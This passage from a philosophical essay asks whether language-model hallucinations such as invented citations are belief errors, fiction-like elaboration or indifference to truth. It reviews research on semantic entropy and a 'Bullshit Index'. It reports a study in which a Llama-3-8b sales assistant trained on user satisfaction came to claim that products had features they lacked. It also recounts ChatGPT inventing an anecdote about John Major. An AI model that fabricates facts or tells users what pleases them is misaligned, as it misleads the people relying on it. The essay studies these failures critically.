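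The fox reference could have arisen the same way. Once "Hartley and Osei" is in the text, the title has to sound like one zoologists would write and the page range has to suit a journal article, but any details that fit will do. Van Leeuwen describes the blending of two religions similarly, as "exploratory constraint satisfaction", in which people look for a combination that neither tradition implies but that keeps the group together and preserves its sense of what is right.

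According to Shanahan and colleagues, a person may say something false because they sincerely believe it, mean to deceive, or tend to make things up. Only the last applies directly to a chatbot, which on their view literally has neither beliefs nor intentions. They call making things up "a natural mode" for a chatbot whose model has had no later training. The character the chatbot plays can still be sincere or deceitful. For example, if a model's training data end before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and it names France, the 2018 winners, as champions, it is playing a truthful person whose knowledge is out of date.

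They also propose telling these cases apart by regenerating the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot is making something up, its answers should vary in meaning, whereas a "good faith" falsehood like the one in the World Cup example should come back much the same each time. Like any measure of spread, this test can distinguish confabulations from misconceptions but not inventions from guesses. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday would count as made up even if they were guesses.

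The account is also hard to apply to current chatbots. Shanahan and colleagues restrict it to base models and say it is unclear how later training affects it. One could extend it by saying that GPT-5-mini, which left most of SimpleQA unanswered, plays an assistant who admits ignorance, while o4-mini plays one who bluffs. But because some character would do almost anything a model might do, the extended account fits any result without predicting it. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) describes role-play as a framing that lets people use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". This modest claim about vocabulary would hold whatever mechanism produced the fox article.

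A harder problem is whose attitude the invention would express. A novelist might write about a professor who cites a book that does not exist. Within the story, the professor factually believes in the book, while the novelist has made it up. On the role-play account, the assistant corresponds to the professor and the underlying system would correspond to the novelist, but Shanahan and colleagues deny that this system has any beliefs or goals of its own. They explain why the output resembles elaboration, but free elaboration is a property of attitudes, and their account provides none.

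### The user's make-believe

Several philosophers argue that conversations with chatbots are a kind of fiction. Mallory (2023) begins *Fictionalism about Chatbots* with a puzzle about meaning. On most theories, words mean something only if the speaker has communicative intentions, follows linguistic conventions or stands in the right causal relation to the things the words name. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions, so their output should be meaningless. Yet somebody who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

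Mallory's solution comes from Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In a children's game where the floor is lava, the carpet is a prop, an object that determines what the players should imagine. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. A banana can serve as the dagger that kills Caesar, and if cracks in a rock spelled out a story about three bears, people could still enjoy the story. Mallory thinks a chatbot's text is a prop of this kind, which users treat as the speech of a fictional character.

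Mallory applies this view to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to parody a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded. Mallory thinks she imagined that the program was an intelligent agent while believing that it was not, and that this combination is perfectly rational. He distinguishes imagining from delusion by how each interacts with a person's desires and evidence, much as Van Leeuwen distinguishes attitudes by their functional roles.

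People can also learn about the real world from make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. On this account, the student with the fox reference imagines that a knowledgeable assistant has recommended an article, then acts on the recommendation in the real world by ordering the article from a library. Relying on make-believe in this way works for Ouagadougou but fails for the fox article, just as relying on a badly drawn map would.

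But in Mallory's account only the users make believe, as when someone pretends that a banana is a dagger. The same is true in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024), which describes users pretending that an artificial agent has a life of its own that continues when nobody is looking. Users could play this game just as well with a program that looked up every answer in a table and was never wrong. Fictionalism therefore does not support the claim that *models* invent as storytellers do. Mallory separates the meaning of a chatbot's text from what the network represents internally. He notes that a parrot's brain may represent plenty of things even if its speech means nothing.

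More recent criticism has concentrated on ethics. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that fictionalism helps explain how people deal with chatbots but argues that it does not resolve the ethical concerns they raise. The fox article raises a similar but smaller concern, because a student who cites it in an essay is no longer engaging in make-believe.

### Whether hallucinated answers read more like stories

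If models make things up as storytellers do, their hallucinations might read more like stories than their truthful answers do. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Confabulation*. They define confabulation as a "narrative impulse" to arrange the available information into a consistent story, inventing plausible details where information is missing. This definition is close to free elaboration. It is also a third sense of "confabulation", which does not require the invented details to change when someone repeats the question.

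To measure how story-like a text is, Sui and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or non-stories. A text's "narrativity" is the probability the classifier gives that it is a story. Given one story and one non-story from test data, classifiers of this kind scored the story higher about five times in six. Sui and colleagues then scored hallucinated and truthful replies from three collections of dialogue. The last column below shows the difference between the mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the replies' scores.

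| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean, hallucinated | Mean, truthful | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | People and older models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 |

Sui and colleagues report that hallucinated replies have the higher mean score in every collection. But the difference is largest in FaithDial, where people wrote the replies, and nearly disappears in HaluEval, the only collection whose hallucinations all come from a language model. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random hallucinated reply outscores a random truthful one about 65 times in 100 in FaithDial, but only about 53 times in 100 in HaluEval. Among HaluEval's most story-like replies, the order is even slightly reversed, since the top quarter of truthful replies starts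 at 0.768 and the top quarter of hallucinated ones at 0.759. This is fairly good evidence that people tell stories when they depart from their sources, but weak evidence that ChatGPT does.

Some of the difference in FaithDial may also come from what counts as truthful. The truthful group includes replies that the annotators labelled "generic" or "uncooperative", and a reply that says very little is unlikely to contain a story.

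Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to 43,842 replies, using each reply's narrativity to predict whether it was at least partly hallucinated. The coefficient was 0.631, with a standard error of 0.059, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect is small. With their intercept of 0.368, raising a reply's narrativity from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the predicted probability of hallucination from 66% to 69%. They found that story-like replies were also more coherent, but the pseudo-R² of the coherence model was 0.004, so narrativity barely helps predict how coherent a particular reply will be.

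Even a large effect would not reveal an attitude. Sui and colleagues borrow the term "confabulation" from psychiatry, where it refers to patients producing false memories with no intention to deceive. These patients tell stories, but Van Leeuwen's competence clause would treat their false memories as errors in factual belief. We should therefore expect some errors to be story-like too. Story-like form also doesn't explain the page numbers in the fox reference, which are among the details that most need explaining.

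### A birthplace and a page number

The definition of free elaboration provides a more direct test than style does. Suppose a model outputs "Kraków" when asked where a little-known Polish physicist was born, although nothing in its training data gives his birthplace. Suppose it also outputs an invented starting page, 212, for the fox article. To count as free elaboration, each detail must come from imagination, belong to the same class of attitude as its starting point, and be something that no rational inference could support.

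It is hard to say whether either detail comes from imagination. The model may have arrived at Kraków by something close to inference, since information about where other Polish physicists were born would make some cities more probable than others. Nothing comparable favors 212, so the model draws it at random from plausible numbers. A random draw may not count as imagining, though a novelist who needs a page number probably could not say why 212 came to mind either.

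The requirement that the products belong to the same class does not distinguish the two details. In each case the model uses stored information, about physicists or about journals, to produce a new statement. Nobody has shown that the state behind the new statement is the same kind of state as those behind the stored information.

Rational support distinguishes hallucinations from free elaboration. If 12% of the Polish physicists in the training data were born in Kraków and 10% in Warsaw, with smaller shares elsewhere, then Kraków is the best single guess for where a particular Polish physicist was born, and induction supports it with a confidence of about 0.12. That is far too low to justify stating flatly that he was born there. But jumping to a conclusion is a common fault in forming factual beliefs, whereas free elaboration requires that inference *cannot* support the product. If Van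 Leeuwen knew that people who buy almonds often buy cashews too, he would have a weak reason to expect cashews in his cupboard, and expecting them would not be free elaboration.

Page 212 has no such inductive support. If the journal's volumes run to 600 pages, induction supports a first page between 1 and 600, but it does not favour 212 over 213. Of the two details, only the page number is a candidate for free elaboration. Many other hallucinations, such as a scientist's likely employer or a plausible co-author from the same department, fail the test because induction supports them, as it does Kraków. A single invented biography may well contain both kinds of detail.

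A candidate for free elaboration may still be a plain guess. The model's information about a little-known chemist doesn't favour 14 March over 15 March as a birthday, just as its information about journals doesn't favour 212 over 213, so the birthday passes this part of the test too. Requiring free elaboration to introduce a new object would not help. Van Leeuwen counts Jonathan Edwards's claim about God's anger as a clear case, and it only added a comparison between people whom Edwards's congregation already believed in.

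The remaining difference is that the chemist has a birthday, while the fox article does not exist and so has no first page. This is a difference in the world, but it may not be reflected in the model. If the article existed and the model had never learned its page numbers, the model might have drawn "212" from the same probabilities.

### Faith or fiction

If the page number is a free elaboration, the model could be more like Edwards or more like a novelist, depending on whether it has the other marks of religious credence. It is unclear what signs of those marks a model could show.

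Perceived normative orientation would apply only if the model treated citing Hartley and Osei as right because the citation follows from its attitude to them, as a believer might feel about a sacrifice to the ancestors. Developers do train chatbots to be helpful, so stating a reference may serve something like a chatbot's idea of the good. But that good consists in helping the student, and a real article would help much more.

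Vulnerability to special authority has a slightly better counterpart in language models. The developer's opening text sets up the character, and no user has to accept evidence for it. Van Leeuwen thinks free elaboration usually needs some initial credences from a special authority to build on, and the opening text likewise gives the model something to build on. But a director's instructions do the same for an actor. A chatbot may also drop a claim whenever any user objects, but this doesn't strengthen the parallel, because it is deference to everybody rather than to a revered figure.

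Van Leeuwen also came to describe religious credences as voluntary, meaning that people in some sense choose them. GPT-5-mini's answers changed greatly when its instructions changed. Even if this reflects some choice, it would not be evidence of credence in particular, because people also choose what to imagine and what to guess.

The purpose of elaboration in religion suggests a further contrast. In *Group identity and the willful subversion of rationality*, Van Leeuwen argues that religious credence purposely departs from rational thought so that people can belong to a group. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagines a thief threatening to kill his children unless he opens a safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Someone whose loyalty ignores evidence and incentives is similarly hard to lure away, so the group can rely on them.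 This is why credences are often false or strange. Any rational person might hold a fully rational belief, so holding it would not mark anyone out as a member.

A model that produced credences to signal loyalty would presumably produce odd ones, but invented references are ordinary. The fox article misleads the student because it looks like thousands of others. If it resembles any human invention, it resembles the incidental detail in a realistic novel, such as a street name or a train time, which is not meant to attract attention. Fictional imagining therefore fits invented specifics better than religious credence does.

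The comparison with religion holds up better in one respect. Konrad Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in a commentary on Van Leeuwen's theory, argues that people can elaborate freely on religious beliefs because of what those beliefs are for. Directions to a shop are useful only if they are accurate, but belief in a vengeful god can make people cooperate whether or not the god exists, so nothing about the belief's function stops people from adding to it. The first stage of a model's training is somewhat similar, because it rewards text that resembles the training data, and an invented reference can closely resemble real ones. But the student needs the reference for the same reason a traveller needs directions. The lack of constraint would therefore come from how the model learned, even though people use its answers for mundane purposes.

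### Whether there is a second attitude at all

All this assumes that Van Leeuwen has found two attitudes, which Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University, denies. Levy (2017) identifies the resistance of religious beliefs to evidence as a central part of Van Leeuwen's theory, but he thinks the difference in behaviour has another source.

Van Leeuwen's *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* reports Levy's explanation that many religious ideas are hard to think with. People who have studied mechanics at university still believe the formula for a falling body, d = ½gt², but they use intuitive physics to judge how an object will move because the formula is too slow to apply while the object is in the air. Religious beliefs may likewise fail to guide people on weekdays because they are hard to process outside a religious setting, which makes them *seem* less true there.

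Van Leeuwen replies that "God is watching" is easy to understand on any day of the week. Research on religion suggests that popular ideas about gods spread because they are intuitive, since people think of a god much like a person with a few special powers. None of the studies Levy cites on difficult processing was about religious ideas. Van Leeuwen also complains that Levy uses "factual belief" loosely and that his arguments therefore miss the distinction as Van Leeuwen draws it.

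The behavioural evidence is not decisive for either Van Leeuwen or Levy. In a study of Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco, everyone who chose while the call to prayer was audible picked the most charitable option, but fewer than half did so in the twenty minutes after it. Van Leeuwen takes this as a sign of an attitude that depends on the setting. But a driver with an ordinary factual belief in speed cameras may also slow down only when passing a sign that mentions them. The call to prayer could be a similar reminder, which is close to what Levy proposes.

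Levy has since argued instead that people reasonably acquire most of their beliefs from others they take to be competent and well-meaning. A churchgoer who learns from a pastor that a snake spoke in Eden is doing the same thing as a student who learns from an astronomy professor that E = mc², except that the churchgoer is unlucky in the source. In *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, Levy claims that content explains many of the cases but "far from all", which leaves room for another attitude. Van Leeuwen answers that testimony cannot explain the deliberate side of faith. When Jesus told Thomas that those who believe without seeing are blessed, he was asking for a different way of believing, not just more trust in witnesses.

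Ordinary beliefs are also messier than Van Leeuwen's theory suggests. People hold on to false claims about the climate despite strong evidence, and often fail to draw obvious inferences from what they believe. If factual beliefs often lack the marks too, the evidence may fit the simpler hypothesis that religious beliefs are just beliefs. Van Leeuwen would say that stubborn claims about the climate have themselves become credences, because "Anything can be sacralized". He may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if every belief that doesn't fit can be reclassified as a credence. Talmont-Kaminski makes a similar complaint, and adds that nobody has shown that the marks regularly occur together. To show this, researchers would have to measure a representative sample of attitudes across cultures and see whether they cluster.

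That gap matters for models even if Van Leeuwen is right about people. If nobody has shown that the marks occur together in people, then evidence of free elaboration in a model gives little reason to expect the other marks.

If Levy is right, there is no separate religious attitude for a model's hallucinations to resemble, and the oddities of invented specifics would have to be explained by their content. Kalai and colleagues stress that page numbers and birthdays are arbitrary and often rare in the training data, which could explain the oddities. This would favour the view that hallucinations are errors. Hallucinations could still be compared to fiction, however, because Levy can hold that religious belief is belief without denying that imagining is a different attitude.

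Testimony also doesn't explain where new claims come from. It may well explain the beliefs of Edwards's congregation, who heard about God's anger from a preacher they trusted. A model that repeats a common misconception is in roughly their position. But Edwards, or whoever he borrowed from, had to come up with the comparison between the living and the damned without a source. The same question arises when a model invents a specific detail, because no earlier text contained it.

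## The case that a language model takes no attitude to what it writes

Both accounts so far depend on the fox article having come from some state of the model, such as a mistaken belief, a guess or an imaginative addition. If a language model has no such states, it makes no sense to ask whether the article was an error or an elaboration, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a shuffled pack of cards was mistaken or telling a story when the queen of hearts came out on top.

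Some philosophers who take this position call a chatbot's output "bullshit", a technical term for speech produced without concern for truth. Others compare the model to a library, which contains meaningful text but has no beliefs about it.

### Indifference to truth

In a 1986 essay, Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" the technical sense of saying something without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. He is bullshitting even if the remark is true.

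In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT does not intend to state truths, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, the conclusion follows directly. If it has some, they presumably reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. As Fisher explains, the philosophers call what it produces "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what one is doing, which a mindless program could not have.

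On this view, a chatbot's correct answers are bullshit too. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, points out that a model predicts each next word in the same way whether its answer turns out right or wrong, and concludes that "There's nothing there to do the caring." A false answer is therefore not a malfunction. Under Van Leeuwen's competence clause, the fox article is not a performance error, because the model's only competence is producing plausible continuations. The article is not free elaboration either, because the model has no attitude to elaborate.

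The argument depends on what "indifferent" means. The politician could have considered whether his remark was true but did not bother. Fisher points out that if indifference is a mental state like his, a mindless machine cannot have it. If it is merely the absence of an attitude, a mindless machine has it automatically, but then it is doubtful that the machine *says* anything to be indifferent about, any more than wind in the trees says "shhh". The politician's disregard for truth is itself an attitude, so attributing it to a model adds another attitude to factual belief and religious credence. Only the absence of any attitude would make the original choice between those two misposed.

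Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning mental states. A model does it when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with content it has not assessed for truth or falsity. By this definition the chemist's invented birthday is bullshit, but the lighthouse keeper's name is not, because the user asked for a story. The model may have drawn both from equally flat distributions. We could then distinguish fact from fiction by the user's request, without knowing anything about the model's attitude.

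In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such incident. The chatbot described a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, with photographers and Major's good-natured smile. A month later it answered the same prompt by denying any record of the event, although other users could still get false accounts. Fisher concludes that models can bullshit but need not. In her view, if a program checks the text against an outside source before the user sees it, the result is no longer bullshit, even if the source is poor. So if a search tool had found the fox article in a careless bibliography, citing it would be much like holding a false belief taken from a bad book.

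*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the indifference to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that uses people's ratings of answers. It argues that the ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so nothing in this stage trains the model to be truthful. This is too strong as a general claim, because a rater who knows the right answer may well mark down a wrong one, and developers can also reward answers that match verified ones. The claim is more plausible for references, since a rater who doesn't look up the fox article can't tell that it is invented.

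Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to the term "bullshit" because a bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to its truth but is not bullshitting. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025), the journal article behind that piece, he argues that earlier replies, including Fisher's, do not fully answer the Glasgow argument on its own terms.

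Routledge's other objection, which bears more directly on hallucination, is that a model can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the earth's magnetic field, but it still helps us find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. This is a good reason not to call the model indifferent, but tracking alone does not show that it has an attitude, since a compass has no beliefs about north. The comparison also does not help with the fox article, because there was no true surname to track after "by Hartley and".

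### Meaning without a speaker

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, which pass on information people have produced. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea into a theory of meaning they call bibliotechnism, then raise a problem for it.

The theory distinguishes two ways a written word can refer to something. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has *basic* reference to the poet. The same word in a later copy of the biography has *derivative* reference, because a causal chain leads back to what the biographer wrote. It would refer to him even if the copy were made by accident, such as by a loose page blowing into a faulty photocopier. By definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference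 or meaning. If language models have none of these, their words must have derivative meaning or no meaning at all.

This seems hard to reconcile with models writing new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer with a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful. Its name comes from people who used it, and its structure from a sentence that somebody wrote.

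A language model does something similar on a much larger scale. It learns from intelligible text and produces more of it, and if developers trained it on gibberish, it would presumably produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence makes the copied words a meaningful sentence. A program that drew each word independently would lack this dependence, so if it happened to print a sentence about Shakespeare, the sentence as a whole would mean no more than a pattern the wind made in sand.

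Bibliotechnism can therefore explain the fox article as a false recombination, like the sentence about Obama. The article's words and format come from what people have written, and nobody, including the model, needed to think that the article existed.

### The novel reference problem

Lederman and Mahowald's problem for bibliotechnism concerns names. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, and died by execution during the Thermidorian Reaction. The natural reading is that this is Robespierre. The argument then has four steps:

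1. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in this text.
2. If the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, the name can refer to him only derivatively.
3. The reference cannot derive from earlier uses of the name in the training data, because presumably nobody there had used it for Robespierre.
4. Either the reference derives from human attitudes in some other way, or the model has attitudes of its own.

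In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it. The problem is more acute here because even the thing named did not exist until the model produced it. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to succeed at this task but did not test it systematically.

They consider four other sources from which the reference might derive, and object to each:

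- *Human feedback in training.* Models without such feedback could probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- *The developers' intentions.* Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure sentence probabilities. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
- *The user's intentions.* A random process could generate the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
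- *The reader's understanding.* They find this the most promising, but a reader can understand words written by the wind just as well, and those mean nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald's own suggestion relies on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. A good explanation must be simple and must predict what the system would do in other circumstances. Supposing that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains what it wrote and predicts its answers to further questions about her. Anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald claim no more than this, and they note that spiders may have beliefs too.

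The first step is open to doubt because GPT-4 may have written the clues without settling on anyone. Shanahan and colleagues observed that in Twenty Questions, a chatbot can name an object at the end without having chosen one at the start. Saint-Just, for example, also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with Robespierre. If GPT-4 sometimes named him instead when asked to reveal the answer, it would be unclear whom "Marion Starlight" had referred to. The picture task avoids this problem because the drawing is already in the text when the model names its parts.

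### A name that refers to nothing

"Hartley and Osei" differs from "Marion Starlight" because no such authors exist, so bibliotechnism has no new reference to explain. "Hartley" is meaningful as a surname because thousands of people have used it for many different Hartleys, but here it refers to none of them. If the model had instead attributed the invented title to a well-known zoologist, her name would refer to her derivatively, and the citation would be a false statement about her.

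This is not evidence against attitudes, because people with beliefs also coin names that refer to nothing. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from Mercury's orbit that there was another planet near the sun. Astronomers called it Vulcan, but it does not exist. The name is as empty as the name Tobias that a novelist gives a lighthouse keeper, but Le Verrier was sincerely mistaken and the novelist is not.

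Suppose the student asks where Hartley works and the chatbot names a university. An interpretationist could say that the chatbot takes Hartley to exist. But a novelist would also give a character an employer, and so would a program that only continued the conversation in a plausible way. The invented name alone favours neither side. How the model uses the name later might help, especially when evidence turns up that Hartley does not exist.

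### Beliefs defined by their function

Functionalists define a belief by what it does, so on their view a model that only predicts tokens could still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that people who argue otherwise mistakenly infer how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution favours reproduction, but people came to track the truth about some things. Likewise, a model will predict text about birthdays better if it represents which statements about them are true.

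Such a model would differ from a compass by having an internal state that marks claims as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and by using that state to compute its output. Calling this state a belief would help people predict what the model will write, and perhaps change it by altering the state. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like representation (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and leave open whether any model meets them.

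*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories allow "language agents" to have beliefs. These agents are programs that combine a language model with components such as stored plans and memories. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because it can require an internal organization closer to a human's. A chatbot that only answers the student's question has fewer of the features that make the case for agents persuasive.

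Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the concept of belief is useful for describing language models. They inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, and that predictability generally rises with capability. This is good evidence that the concept is useful, but it concerns degrees of confidence, so it cannot show whether the attitude is factual belief or something more like religious credence.

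The functional reply is also stronger when a model recalls something than when it invents something. A model may well have a state that tracks the capital of France and guides its answer, but no state that tracks whether Hartley and Osei wrote anything. It would then have beliefs about France but no attitude to the fox article, even though it gives both answers in the same tone.

### Evidence against indifference

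If a model were indifferent to truth, what it claims should not depend on what it represents as true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this into a measure, the Bullshit Index. For each statement they record p, the probability the model gives to its being true, and y, which is 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false. To obtain p they ask a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of the first token of the answer. The index is

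BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average values of p for statements claimed as true and as false, σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements claimed as true, and r is the correlation between p and y.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it affirms the first and last and denies the other two, the affirmed and denied statements both have an average probability of 0.55, so r is zero and the index is 1. A liar who denied the first two and affirmed the others would also score 0.01, because lies depend on beliefs too.

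This helps distinguish hallucinations that follow an inaccurate belief from those that disregard belief altogether. But the support it gives the bullshit account is awkward, because Liang and colleagues explicitly treat models as agents with "effective" beliefs. They have to, since a claim can only depart from a belief if there is one. A sceptic can reply that p is just another output, which the researchers obtained by asking a different question.

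They also tested how training changes the relation between claims and facts. An assistant based on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, helped customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The table shows how often it claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
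| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, the assistant's claims depended much less on the facts. A standard measure of the association between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues argue that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. These results are fairly strong evidence that training can make a model more indifferent to the truth. They also count against the claim that every language model is indifferent by nature, because this one was much less indifferent before the training.

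Making a claim with low confidence does not by itself show indifference to truth. A student who picks the likeliest of several unlikely dates still cares which is right. Better evidence is whether a model withholds answers that are probably wrong, as GPT-5-mini seems to have done on SimpleQA. About 43% of the answers it originally chose to give were right, compared with an estimated 9% of those it added when told to guess. Whatever caused this difference, "indifferent to truth" is a poor description of how the model decided when to answer.

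A model may still take no attitude to what it writes within an answer. GPT-5-mini could decline a whole question, but once a model has written "volume 31, pages" in a reference, it has little room to say "I don't know". A model could therefore be sensitive to truth when deciding whether to recommend an article, yet produce the article's page numbers without regard for truth.

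## Whether hallucinations fall where the model is unsure

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini was right far more often on questions it chose to answer than on those it answered only when researchers told it to guess. Something in the model must therefore differ between questions it is likely to get right and those it isn't, and confidence is the most likely candidate. If hallucinations are guesses, they should be common when a model's confidence is low and rare when it is high.

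The elaboration account predicts much the same for invented details, but the two accounts differ on which questions should produce the most invention. A model that is guessing needs a question that seems to have an answer, while a model that is telling a story doesn't, and may even invent more without one.

### Measuring confidence from outside

Suppose someone asks a model where a minor composer was born, and the model gives "Leipzig" a probability of 0.5, "Dresden" 0.3 and "Halle" 0.2. The simplest measure of its confidence is the probability of the token it writes, which is 0.5 if it writes "Leipzig". Another measure is the gap between the two most probable tokens, here 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which shows whether a second answer is almost as probable as the first. If the model instead gave "Leipzig" 0.5 and spread the rest thinly over a hundred other towns, the first measure would still be 0.5,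 but the gap would rise to nearly 0.5.

Both measures can make a model that knows the answer look uncertain, because it may divide its probability among openings such as "Leipzig", "In" and "The composer". Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring uncertainty over meanings rather than wordings. Three researchers at Oxford introduced it in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) turned it into a general method for detecting confabulations.

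The researchers sample several answers to the same question and sort them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do when the question is what the capital of France is. A second language model makes these judgements. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. If the developer doesn't release token probabilities, the share of the sampled answers that fall in each group can stand in for p(c).

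For example, if five of ten sampled answers name Leipzig, three name Dresden and two name Halle, the semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers name Leipzig, the entropy is ln 1, or 0 nats. If they name ten different towns, it is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples.

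An entropy of 0 shows only that the answers agree. Ten answers repeating the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains would score 0, as would ten answers that Paris is the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors. In one of their examples, a model given identical instructions sometimes said that the cancer drug sotorasib targets the mutant protein KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes said KRAS G12D.

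They tested the method on six open models and five collections of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and school arithmetic. They sampled ten answers to each question. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one was more certain by semantic entropy 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 69% for entropy over the exact wording and 70% for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Low confidence and error therefore go together, but by semantic entropy the wrong answer looked more certain in about a fifth of the pairs.

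Some of these failures come from the measurement. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes gave the correct date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method counted these as two meanings, so it gave a high uncertainty score even though the model was hardly uncertain. Other failures are errors that the model makes consistently, which no measure of how much its answers vary can detect. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a main kind of error, because their method beat a classifier trained to recognise mistakes of every kind. This is only suggestive, since the classifier may have been a poor one, and it did even worse when its training questions differed from the test questions.

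Longer texts need an extra step because their content can vary even when the model is sure of the facts. If a model writes someone's biography twice, it may mention her family once and her profession the next time, which shows uncertainty only about what to include. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 fairly obscure people into 150 claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then measured how much GPT-4's new answers to those questions varied. This found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

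For the fox reference, the choice of question would matter a good deal. Asked "Who studied the night-time ranging of foxes in English cities?", the model might answer Hartley and Osei once, Marsh and Bell the next time, and a third pair after that. The question "In what year did Hartley and Osei publish their study?" already names the authors, so only the year can vary. Averaging over several questions, as Farquhar and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

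When answers vary in this way, it is hard to say that the model believes any of them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a later paper on measuring this variation, says that conflicting answers indicate the absence of a "stable underlying semantic belief". That description applies equally whether the model is guessing or making up an answer as a storyteller would.

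### Obscure facts and fictitious ones

Measures of spread are expensive to apply to long answers from commercial chatbots, so much of the recent evidence concerns how rare a fact is. Rarity should be related to confidence because a model has had less chance to learn a fact that few texts mention. Kalai and colleagues relied on the same idea when they derived their bound from facts that appear only once in the training data.

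Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, looked for hallucinations in subjects where such facts are common. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers. The model under test had to cite a source for every factual claim.

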